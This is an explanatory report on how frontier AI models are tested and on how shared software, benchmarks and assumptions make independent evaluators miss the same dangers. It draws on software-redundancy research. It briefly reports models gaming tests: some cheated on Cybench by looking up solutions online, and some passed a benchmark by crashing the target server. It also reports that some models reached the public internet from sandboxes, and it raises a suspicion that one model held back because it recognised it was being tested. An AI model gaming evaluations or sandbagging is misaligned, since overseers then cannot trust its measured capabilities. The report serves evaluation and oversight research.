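# Shared Evaluation Tools and Evaluators in the Oversight of Frontier AI

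## How frontier models are tested and by whom

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. Around each release, several organisations test the model for dangerous abilities, checking whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks unaided, or speed up AI research. They also test its conduct, for instance whether it deceives the people it works for. Other tests cover its safeguards, which are the refusals its developers train into it and the filters they put around it.

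An evaluation is a single test, consisting of tasks, the conditions in which the model attempts them, and a way of scoring the result. An assessment is one organisation's finished judgement, which may rest on many evaluations. Developers publish their own assessments in a system card, a long document that accompanies the release, and often summarise outside assessments there too.

### The testers

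Companies that build frontier models still do much of the testing themselves, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each built in-house testing frameworks. A developer can test during training, with full access to the model, and fix the problems it finds. But it also has a commercial interest in the results, so its tests lack organisational independence, meaning freedom from control, payment or pressure by the party being assessed.

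Governments have set up their own testing bodies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, was founded in 2023 and had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, evaluates models and develops methods for measuring them. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act and may evaluate them itself. Bodies of this kind meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI reported in July 2026 that the network had gathered in Seoul that year to work on best practice. AISI and CAISI have also tested models together, for example to assess the cyber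 abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

AISI and CAISI depend on developers' willingness to give them early access to models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both as voluntary. The Trump administration asked American developers in 2026 not to give AISI new models before release, then dropped the request, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

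Third-party evaluators are neither developers of the model nor government bodies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of a non-profit's comparison of AI companies, has a list of what outsiders tested for one developer:

- METR: automation of AI research, models that copy themselves and run out of anyone's control, and deliberate sabotage.
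- Apollo Research: covert and deceptive behaviour.
- SecureBio: biological risk, through written questions, multi-step tasks and manual probing.
- FAR.AI: jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards.
- Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), a security company: simulated attacks on networks, evasion of detection, and the finding and exploiting of software flaws.

CAISI and AISI both tested the same developer's models for cyber, biological and chemical capabilities. People read their reports as checks on one another because the tests overlap.

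### One test in eight steps

Suppose a government institute and a private evaluator both want to know whether a new model could break into an ordinary company's network. In their task, the model starts with a junior employee's login and must retrieve a secret string of text from the payroll server. Getting from the initial question to a release decision takes eight steps, and the two testers may draw on the same source at each one.

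Testing starts with a threat model, an account of who might do harm, how, and with what resources. Suppose two testers take theirs from the same published framework, which describes a criminal with little skill who uses a public model for an afternoon. Neither will test for a well-funded group that lets the model run for weeks, or for a model that attacks without being asked. Later steps won't add the missing threats, because the testers write tasks only for the threats in their threat model.

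The payroll exercise is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the secret string is the flag. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers reuse across models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists one developer's mix of tests: the benchmarks CyberGym and Cybench, 23 private challenges that the developer built with Irregular, and simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines that it built with Carnegie Mellon University. If the institute and the private evaluator both take the payroll task from a public benchmark, any faults in the task affect both results. A walkthrough on the internet raises both scores. A wrong setting that leaves no route to the payroll server lowers both to zero, and both evaluators then report that the model cannot do the task. In 2025, Hamin and Edelman described a search of CAISI's own logs for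 cheating, which found that models succeeded on Cybench by looking up solutions online in at least 0.3% of logs.

A model on its own only produces text. A scaffold of prompts, tools and a control loop turns it into an agent that can run commands, read the results and try again. Elicitation is a tester's effort to get the model's best performance through prompts, tools and extra attempts. An evaluation framework is the software that feeds tasks to a model, runs its tools, scores its answers and keeps the logs. The main example is Inspect, which AISI wrote and METR and Apollo Research also use. Two testers might both run the same framework's default agent. If that agent stops after fifty commands and breaking into a payroll server takes eighty, both will report that the model failed, even though an attacker who allowed more commands would succeed.

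Advice on elicitation can spread an error in the same way. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI suggested ways to get the most out of its model, while SecureBio kept control of its own methods. It makes sense for testers to listen, because the developer knows its model best. But if they all get the same poor advice, they will all underestimate what the model can do.

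The agent works inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment. For cyber tests, the sandbox usually contains a command line, a code editor and standard security tools. If the institute and the private evaluator use copies of the same sandbox, a missing tool makes the model fail in both sets of tests. A gap in the network settings can help the model pass by letting it look for hints online, and may also let it reach machines that belong to someone else. Evaluators sometimes allow internet access deliberately. OpenAI explained in 2026 that AISI had left it on in a cyber test so that agents could find their own tools, whereas Irregular had meant to keep its tests offline. OpenAI's models reached the public internet in both cases.

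A grader then decides whether the attempt counts. The grader can be a program, a person or another AI model, and AISI's *Inspect* includes components for comparing text and for scoring by a model. The payroll task needs only a text comparison, because the string is either right or wrong. But the comparison doesn't check how the model got the string. If whoever built the task also left a copy in a folder that every employee can open, a model can find it there, and both testers' graders will record a break-in that never took place. Hamin and Edelman found a similar fault in an internal CAISI benchmark, where in at least 4.8% of logs the model had passed by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. Mistakes like these make a model look more dangerous than it is. An AI grader can also overlook harmful behaviour, and two testers who use the same grader will then both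 miss it.

Statistics come in because a model does not perform the same way every time. If it reaches the payroll server in 3 tries out of 10, the success rate is 30%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 60%. Testers also choose what to count. A common measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p,

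pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

so a model that succeeds once in ten tries scores 10% on pass@1 and 72% on pass@12. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), one developer reports pass@12 for cyber challenges and often pass@1 for self-improvement tasks. If both testers of the payroll task report only pass@1, both make a model look weak that an attacker with a dozen tries would find quite useful. Extra attempts also do nothing about a fault in the task. A thousand runs against a server with no way in give a very precise zero.

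Interpretation means deciding what a test result implies outside the test. AISI's Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network, designed without a planted route for an attacker. The institute spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI notes in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it had switched off the cyber safeguards, so the figures do not describe the public version. It also presented them as a minimum of what the models can do. A model's failure on the payroll task could be misread as proof that the model is incapable of it. If the institute and the private evaluator both assume, for example, that failure on this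 task rules out any danger to larger networks, they can reach the same wrong conclusion from two sound measurements.

The last step is deciding whether to release the model, to whom, and with what safeguards. The developer decides, often using thresholds it wrote itself. OpenAI's thresholds are in its Preparedness Framework, where the upper levels are High and Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the model had reached Critical for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access it could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened the model's protections because of this finding, but still released it. The two payroll results go to the same developer and are compared with the same threshold, so if that threshold is in the wrong place, the decision can be wrong even when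 both assessments are correct.

### Outside assessments in one system card

OpenAI published the card for GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. It classed the model as Critical for cyber and High for biological and chemical capabilities. It also classed it as High for AI self-improvement, a first among the models it has released. Outside results appear in the card next to OpenAI's own. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, summarised them, mostly by comparison with the previous model, GPT-6 Astra:

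| Tester | Subject | Finding on GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology | Slightly lower on tests for the High level, slightly higher on tests for Critical |
| Sequitur Research | Biology | Large improvements |
| SecureBio | Biology | Some improvements, some declines |
| AISI | Cyber | At the frontier |
| Irregular | Cyber | No improvement |

The biology results conflict less than they seem to, because the testers measured different things. According to the card's text in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), Sequitur tested how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out on its own. Much of SecureBio's work consisted of hard questions. The model scored about 61% on SecureBio's virology test, about three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra, but did worse than before on molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. All of these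 results may be right, but because no test repeated another, the results are not much help in finding each other's errors.

thezvi suspects a single cause behind the weaker scores: evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which may have led GPT-6.2 Astra to hold back. This is a guess, and ordinary differences between the tests could explain the pattern too. OpenAI did report more signs of such awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. If the guess is right, the cause lies in the model and can reach every tester, however different their software and tasks.

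In the table of contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the biology part has headings for the evaluations that OpenAI used to assess the High and Critical levels, and a separate heading for "Additional informational assessments". The section numbers that thezvi gives for the outside results from Sequitur and SecureBio seem to place both under the informational heading. On paper, then, OpenAI based its biology classification on its own tests.

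Outside testing still led OpenAI to change the model before release. SecureBio got access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. In a test about evading the screening of DNA orders, it found that an early variant with the external filters off refused only 2.1% of requests, where earlier pre-release models had refused them all. Variants with full production safeguards refused throughout, so the fault was in a second layer of protection. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every request, and SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

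To judge how separate such results are, a reader has to know how each tester worked. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard under which developers would report what each evaluation tests, how the testers ran it and how the results informed decisions. With this detail, a reader could start to see which of the eight steps two testers had in common. Without it, a reader who learns that five bodies found a model acceptable can't tell how many separate checks the model has passed.

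## Independent assessors and the errors they share

The value of five favourable assessments depends on how likely all five were to be wrong at once. Readers can often find out who employs the assessors, who pays them and whether they compete. These facts help readers judge whether the assessors are independent of the developer, but are much less useful for judging whether they make the same mistakes.

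### Two meanings of independence

Organisational independence is a relation between an assessor and the developer. Error independence is a relation between assessors, and it holds when one assessor's mistake makes another's no more likely. Take a miss, meaning an assessment that fails to detect a danger that is present. For assessors A and B, the condition is

P(B misses | A misses) = P(B misses)

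where the bar stands for "given that".

Assessors can be independent of a developer and still make the same error. For example, two university groups might test a model for cyber abilities without accepting money from its developer. They might also be rivals who would be glad to find a mistake in each other's work. But if both download the same public benchmark, and a wrong server setting in it makes every multi-stage attack impossible, both will report that the model can't carry out such attacks, even if it can.

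A developer might pay two companies to test a model for biological risk, and both would want to be hired again. One might ask the model hard questions written by virologists, while the other gives novices access to the model and watches them work through a laboratory protocol. Errors in the answer key would not affect the laboratory trial, and an unusually clumsy group of novices would not affect the question scores. The companies' methodological errors would therefore be close to independent, even though neither company is organisationally independent.

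Payment from the client could still lead both companies to make the same error. If both soften a borderline finding to please the client, the client's pressure is a common cause, a single fault that makes several assessments fail at once. Ending the payments would remove that common cause but would not fix faulty benchmarks, software bugs or wrong assumptions.

Software engineers ran into the same ambiguity when they began to build "diverse" systems, in which several differently written programs do the same job so that one can cover for another's faults. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, recall that early practitioners called programs independent mainly because the teams writing them had not communicated. The practitioners then made the much stronger assumption that the programs would fail independently in the statistical sense.

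Assessors can also agree on a result that is inaccurate. If two institutes run the same tasks with the same software and both find a success rate of 40%, they have shown that the measurement is repeatable, but not that the answer key is right or that success on these tasks is closely related to the danger. Agreement supports a finding only to the extent that the assessors would have disagreed if one of them had been wrong.

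### What a shared fault does to clean reports

If three assessors each miss a danger 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three miss it 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that 3 of each assessor's 10 percentage points come from a common cause, such as a benchmark they all use. In 3% of cases the common cause makes everyone miss the danger. In the other 97%, each assessor misses it separately about 7.2% of the time, which brings each one's total back to 10%. The chance that all three miss is

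0.03 + 0.97 × 0.072³ ≈ 0.0304

or 3.04%, about thirty times the figure for independent errors. Each assessor is exactly as good as before. A fourth assessor with the same weakness lowers the chance only to 3.00%, and no number of further assessors can bring it below 3%.

To see what this means for someone reading the reports, suppose that before any testing the reader puts the chance of danger at 20%. Suppose too that each assessor raises a false alarm over 5% of harmless models, independently of the others. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the chance that the model is dangerous although every report is clean:

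| Clean reports | All miss, independent errors | All miss, common cause | Danger left, independent errors | Danger left, common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.5% | 0.28% | 0.96% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.04% | 0.03% | 0.88% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 3.00% | 0.003% | 0.91% |

After three clean reports, the remaining probability of danger is about 0.03% if the assessors' errors are independent and about 0.9% with the common cause. A reader who wrongly assumes independence therefore underestimates this probability by a factor of about thirty.

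With the common cause included, the fourth clean report slightly raises the probability that the model is dangerous, from 0.88% to 0.91%. If a dangerous model has already passed three assessors, the shared fault is almost certainly the reason, so a fourth will also pass it about 99% of the time. A harmless model gets a clean report only 95% of the time, because of false alarms. The effect is tiny and would disappear if the assessors also shared their false alarms, but it shows how little evidence another report of the same kind can add.

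These percentages are invented, but some of the conclusions don't depend much on the exact values. Even a small common cause can matter. If it accounted for only 0.1 percentage points of each assessor's 10% miss rate, all three would miss together twice as often as independence predicts. It also matters where testers spend their effort. With the original percentages, halving the errors specific to each assessor lowers the chance that all three miss from 3.04% to 3.00%, while halving the shared errors lowers it to about 1.5%.

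The table assumes that one alarm is enough to make the reader act. A reader who follows the majority misses a danger whenever at least two of the three assessors do, which happens in 2.8% of cases with independent errors and 4.4% with the common cause. Majority rule makes the shared fault matter less, but only because it loses most of the benefit the extra assessors could have provided.

### Why separately built checks still fail together

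Removing every shared component would not make errors independent. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this for computer programs in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, and the proof carries over to assessments. They wrote θ(x) for the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x. For assessments, x is a danger and θ(x) is the proportion of all the assessors one might set up who would miss it. θ is low for a model that writes working attack code at the first request. It is high for a model that succeeds only after days of work, with tools that few testers think to supply.

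Pick two assessors at random who have had no contact and share nothing. For any particular danger their errors are independent, so both miss it with probability θ(x)². But nobody knows beforehand which danger a new model has, so the figure of interest is the average over the dangers it might have:

P(both miss) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Here E[θ] is the average miss rate, and Var(θ), the variance of θ, measures how much dangers differ in how hard they are to catch. If the assessors' misses were independent, the probability that both miss the same danger would be the square of the average. Because a variance is never negative, two assessors miss the same danger at least as often as independence predicts. Eckhardt and Lee also showed that the two figures are equal only if every case that occurs in practice is equally difficult.

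If one assessor misses a danger, that danger is more likely to be hard to detect, so the other assessor is more likely to miss it too.

Suppose nine in ten dangers are fairly easy to spot and 5% of assessors miss each one, while the tenth is hard and 55% miss it. The average miss rate is still 10%, but two assessors both miss a danger in 3.25% of cases instead of 1%, and three all miss it in about 1.7% instead of 0.1%. Littlewood and colleagues give a toy example with five possible inputs and four possible programs. A single program fails 0.58% of the time and a pair fails together 0.37% of the time. Assuming independence would give a joint failure rate of 0.58% squared, or about 0.003%, which is too low by a factor of more than a hundred.

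A shared benchmark or bug is a further source of common error. Eckhardt and Lee assumed that the programs were drawn independently, whereas assessors with a common fault can all miss a danger that would otherwise be easy to catch.

Assessors can do better by using unlike methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, gave each method its own difficulty function, θA for method A and θB for method B. The variance then gives way to a covariance, which measures whether the two functions rise and fall together:

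P(both miss) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

A covariance can be negative when the dangers that method A tends to miss are easy for method B to catch. Suppose that half of all dangers lie in what a model knows, and half in what it can do by itself over many hours. Expert questions miss 2% of the knowledge dangers and 18% of the others. Long simulated tasks miss 18% of the knowledge dangers and 2% of the others, so each method misses 10% overall. Two testers who both rely on expert questions miss the same danger 1.64% of the time. If one of them switches to simulated tasks, this falls to 0.36%, which is lower than the 1% expected if their errors were independent.

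That last result can't be relied on, because according to Littlewood and colleagues there was no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application. They mention one experiment in which the measured correlation was negative, but call it rather contrived. Using different methods still helps when the covariance is positive. A pair that uses one method each misses no more often than the average of two same-method pairs, one for each method, and it misses less often if different things are difficult for the two methods. This comparison holds accuracy fixed, because a very different method can leave the pair worse off if it is also much less accurate.

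Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* extends these models from software to redundant systems in general. The algebra is the same whatever is being checked, but the size of the variance can differ. Measuring it for AI assessments would require giving many assessors many AI models whose dangers were already known. Without such a trial, the formula gives only the direction of the error.

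Testing joint reliability directly is not much more promising. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that an engineer must see about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails on no more than one demand in a thousand. AISI's thirty-odd frontier systems are far fewer. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs, experiments can't justify assuming that separate programs fail independently, and intuitive arguments are too weak to replace experiments. Anyone who claims that three assessors together miss only one danger in a thousand faces the same difficulty.

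### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Experiments on ordinary software have measured how often separately written programs fail together. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions at once, and a vote decides between their outputs. The idea dates from 1978, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), and its cost long confined it mostly to safety-critical systems. Interest has revived now that language models can write the extra versions cheaply.

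Knight and Leveson reported a direct test in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students in advanced classes, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch a missile at the object detected. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment with the same problem exposed ambiguities in it. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another.

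Each student got fifteen sets of practice data with the correct outputs. Each finished program then had to pass its own set of 200 random cases, so that the entry test would not filter the same faults out of all of them. All 27 programs then ran on one million random inputs. A program failed an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a 28th program, which the researchers called the gold program. The gold program had already been through several million test cases.

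The gold program allowed the experiment to find shared errors. Knight and Leveson note that researchers in two earlier studies accepted an output as correct whenever two versions agreed on it, so they could have missed an error common to both. Testers of frontier models have no equivalent of the gold program for most of the dangers they look for.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates imply that this would have happened on about 126 inputs. Three or more programs would have failed together less than once in the million inputs, but they did so 704 times. Eight programs failed together on two inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence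 level, though the evidence against it was stronger than that level suggests.

The students had not copied from each other. All the common faults that the researchers found in a preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, some 3,000 miles apart. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically sound but goes wrong in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, considered only one of the two arrangements in which they do. In a questionnaire, the students also gave similar answers about which parts of the problem had been hardest, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would suggest.

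About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson offer several possible explanations. One is that compilers and testing may tend to catch unusual slips, leaving the misconceptions that many people share. If the same is true of AI evaluations, careful checking by each assessor would make every report more accurate, but a larger share of the remaining errors would be common to several reports. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off for programs, where testing adds reliability but may reduce variety.

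The extra programs still made the system much safer than a single program, though much less safe than the theory had predicted. An average program failed about 700 times in the million tests, and an average group of three, voting by majority, failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed roughly once. These figures are averages, and Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three did considerably worse than some single programs.

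### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, criticized the experiment, as did his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. About five years after the first results came out, Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics mainly objected to the method. They described the work as a casual classroom exercise on a small problem, with too little testing, and argued that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed less often than those in any of the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They said the 200 cases were only an entry check, and that the students had tested their own programs before it. They also argued that the programs on both sides of the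 dispute were small by industrial standards.

The critics also claimed a different result from a UCLA study of six programs, in which only one pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that the number of identical faults doesn't settle whether the programs fail independently, and that they could find no sign that the UCLA team had tested this. Two programs can fail on the same input because of seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the code. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined such faults in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* and offered a model of how this happens. Similarly, two testers in AI evaluations may compare their software, find no bug in common, and still miss the same danger, for example because one stopped the agent too early and the other left out a tool that it needed late in the task.

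The critics also objected that the Virginia and Irvine problem, with its six-page specification, left little room for different solutions. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA specification was more restrictive. Theirs was short because it stated only what the program had to do, whereas UCLA's ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms and intermediate values. Programmers who follow the same detailed instructions will produce similar programs. The equivalent in AI testing would be a standard that fixes the tasks, prompts and scoring for everyone.

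Replication did more than argument to settle the matter. A NASA group led by Eckhardt and including Kelly collected the same kind of data from 20 programs, written at four universities using a development method closely related to UCLA's. The group published its work as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson's reply, this group also had to reject independence. The average program in the study failed on 0.6% of inputs and the average group of three on 0.02%, so redundancy again helped a good deal.

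Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for the problem they had set. They said they did not know whether the result extended to other programs, and they accepted that professional programmers might behave differently from students. Their critics might still be right that a stricter process reduces shared failures, but nobody had shown this in a controlled experiment. The two experiments do establish that competent people who work separately on the same problem can fail together far more often than they would by chance.

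### When the errors are noise in a score

Many assessments report a number, such as a success rate, instead of a finding of danger or safety. Readers may then average the numbers, hoping that the assessors' errors cancel out. How well this works depends on the correlation ρ between those errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

Suppose that n assessors each have an error with variance σ², and that any two of the errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

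σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With m assessors whose errors were unrelated, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent assessors to which the n correlated ones are equivalent:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Suppose n assessors whose errors have correlation ρ are worth m independent assessors. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. With ρ = 0.5, for example, no number of assessors is worth more than two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived results of this kind in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, for sources whose errors follow a joint normal distribution.

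For example, four testers might each measure a success rate with a standard error of 6 percentage points. If their errors are unrelated, the average has a standard error of 3 points. If the correlation between each pair of errors is ρ = 0.5, the standard error of the average is about 4.7 points, so the four testers give only as much precision as 1.6 independent ones. Even with hundreds more testers, it would stay above 4.2 points.

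Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, modelled where such correlations come from. Experts tend to have similar training, look at the same data and use the same aids, such as statistical procedures. In their model, two experts' opinions are more alike when the pieces of evidence they use are correlated and when they weigh the evidence in the same way, and less alike when the experts make random errors. Disagreement between assessors is therefore not valuable in itself, since careless assessors will seem more independent than careful ones.

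Researchers have measured high correlations between human experts. Broomell and Budescu cite ranges of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. In one study, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many advertising pages it would sell, and the average correlation between them was 0.60. By the formula, these thirteen forecasters are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones.

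But that figure is probably too pessimistic, because the measured correlations are between the forecasts, while the formula needs the correlation between their errors. Good forecasters agree partly because they are tracking the same facts. Separating shared knowledge from shared errors requires the right answers, which *Time* had at the end of each year, but for a frontier model they may stay unknown until someone misuses the model.

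### The argument applied to frontier AI

The theory shows that assessors can be wrong together. Whether the assessors of frontier models are, and whether anyone should change how they work, depends on five premises:

1. Assessments of frontier models share components, such as software, benchmarks, graders, evaluators and assumptions.
2. Those components carry errors.
3. The errors affect decisions about the models.
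4. Readers count agreement between the assessments as separate confirmation.
5. More variety would cost less than it gains.

Shared components are easier to document than shared errors, but they prove little without evidence of the errors themselves. When twenty organisations use the same tool, any of them may notice a bug in it. If they report the bugs they find, the tool may contain fewer errors than one that any of them would have built alone, though all twenty organisations will be exposed to each error that remains.

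An error in a shared component can also be harmless if the decision was based on something else. OpenAI seems to have relied on its own tests to classify GPT-6.2 Astra's biological capabilities, so a mistake in an outside test of those capabilities might not have changed the classification. A mistake in SecureBio's test on DNA orders, however, could have affected which variant OpenAI released.

The premise about readers could be false even if every assessment used the same software, because a regulator who knows that three reports rest on one benchmark can treat them as little more than one report. The factor of thirty in the worked example applies only to readers who multiply the miss rates as if the errors were independent. Few readers do this calculation explicitly, but someone who feels much safer after the third clean report than after the first is doing something like it.

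The first four premises, if true, show that people trust agreement between assessments too much, but not that assessors should build more of their own tests. Developers and institutes could instead check the shared components more thoroughly, or publish which components each assessment used so that readers can discount the agreement. In the worked example, halving the shared fault also halved the chance of a joint miss, without adding any new methods. Anyone arguing for variety has to show that it would achieve more than these cheaper remedies for the same money and the same few specialists.

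## Shared evaluation software

Software is the easiest shared component to trace, because testers often name the framework they use and its maintainers publish a record of their changes. AISI, CAISI, METR and Apollo Research now run evaluations with Inspect, a framework that AISI made open source in May 2024. How much this matters depends on which parts of the software they share and how often those parts are wrong.

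### How Inspect runs a test

An Inspect evaluation is a short program, called a task, that joins a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset is a list of samples, each with an input for the model and a target, which is the right answer or some guidance for the grader. The solver gets an answer out of the model. For a quiz, one call to the model is enough, but the payroll exercise described earlier needs an agent. A capture-the-flag example in AISI's guide to the software runs as follows:

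1. Inspect takes a challenge from the dataset and copies its files into a sandbox, in this case a Docker container with its own files and programs.
2. A built-in agent called react gives the model its instructions and a list of tools, here a command line and Python.
3. The model asks to run a command. Inspect passes the command into the sandbox and returns the output.
4. The model carries on until it submits an answer or reaches a limit, which is 30 messages in the example. It gets up to three attempts.
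5. A scorer called includes checks whether the submitted answer contains the flag.
6. Inspect saves a log of the messages, commands, settings and scores.

Inspect runs outside the sandbox. According to UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, everything that happens inside the sandbox starts with a command from Inspect. This setup helps keep the tested model away from the program that scores it.

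### Framework, library and Playbook

The core framework provides this machinery but does not include any specific tests. AISI develops it with Meridian Labs, where Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, is a founder. More than 240 people have contributed code.

Inspect Evals is a separate library of over 200 ready-made tests, many of them new versions of benchmarks that other researchers had published with their own code. AISI, the non-profit Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute helped found it in 2024. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains it, according to UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). Testers can write their own tasks and use the core without the library, but those who run the same test from the library also share its prompts, questions and answer checks.

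On 18 June 2026, AISI added its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the rest of its set-up with links to the code it has released. The Playbook has five layers: Evaluate (Inspect itself), Isolate (containment), Connect (access to model providers), Run (the researchers' working platform) and Scale (hosting very large models). An organisation could follow all five to build something close to a copy of AISI, which is one of the uses AISI suggests. It could then write every test itself and still share AISI's assumptions about containment and model access.

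Another package, UK AISI's *Inspect Cyber*, standardises cyber tests. A tester describes an evaluation in one configuration file and its simulated network in another. The package also encourages testers to verify that each task has a solution. This check would catch the earlier fault in which no attacker could reach the payroll server and two testers reported a false zero. The shared software would therefore remove an error that both testers made, provided they do the check.

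### What users inherit

Users can replace almost every part of Inspect, but they get something usable if they don't:

| Layer | What comes ready-made | What a user can substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | The questions and targets of a library test | Any questions, from a file or an online collection |
| Solver | A single model call, or the react agent | Custom code, or an outside agent such as Claude Code |
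| Tools | Command line, Python, text editor, web search, with a cap on output length | Custom tools and other caps |
| Sandbox | Docker | Kubernetes, virtual machines, cloud services |
| Scorer | Text comparison, multiple choice, or grading by a model | Custom scorers and any grader model |
| Log | Inspect's file format and viewer | Other tools for reading and searching logs |

Some default settings can change a result. One of the standard scorers has the tested model grade its own answers unless the user names another grader. An early version of Inspect limited a model's reply to 1,024 tokens (pieces of words) by default. Version 0.3.23 doubled the limit, according to a copy of the release notes at Safety CLI. Until then, every tester who kept the default cut off longer replies at the same point. AISI has since shown that raising the limits on how much computing an agent can use changes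 both the agent's measured capability and how fast the frontier appears to move.

Upgrading can also change a default. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in September 2026 the tools for command sessions and text editing switched from running with full administrator rights to using the sandbox's default account. In most sandboxes that account is the administrator. In the others, an agent that needs administrator rights might now fail at a task it could do in August, unless the tester restores the old setting.

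A replacement part may come from the same supplier as the original. UK AISI's *Inspect Extensions* lists eight alternative sandboxes, five of them from AISI or Meridian Labs.

### Who uses it

AISI runs many of its frontier evaluations on Inspect. CAISI also uses Inspect as its framework for running evaluations, according to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Mischa Spiegelmock of METR called Inspect "absolutely central" to the organisation's evaluations when AISI released the Playbook. METR has built a cloud platform, Hawk, on Inspect and contributes code to Inspect's core. Apollo builds all its new tests on Inspect.

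UK AISI, CAISI, METR and Apollo share sandbox plugins as well as the core software. UK AISI reports that it helped the other three adopt its plugins, which it also uses itself. A wrong network setting in one plugin could therefore affect tests at all four organisations.

There is less evidence about other users. AISI reports that other government institutions have adopted Inspect and the sandboxing toolkit, but does not name them. It also counts companies among the users, but names no frontier developer. Allaire says he created Inspect so that governments, researchers and AI developers could work together on testing. First-hand statements establish overlap only among outside assessors. If developers' in-house frameworks are different programs, comparing their results with those of outside assessors could still expose a fault in Inspect.

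Other evaluation tools may also run on Inspect. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, has its own evaluation tool, lighteval. Its developers added Inspect as a backend, the part that does the work behind the tool's commands, so that they would no longer have to write and maintain that part themselves, according to lighteval's *Adds inspectai (#1022)*. A reader who saw one result from lighteval and another from Inspect might not realize that both came from the same implementation.

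### Why Apollo gave up its own framework

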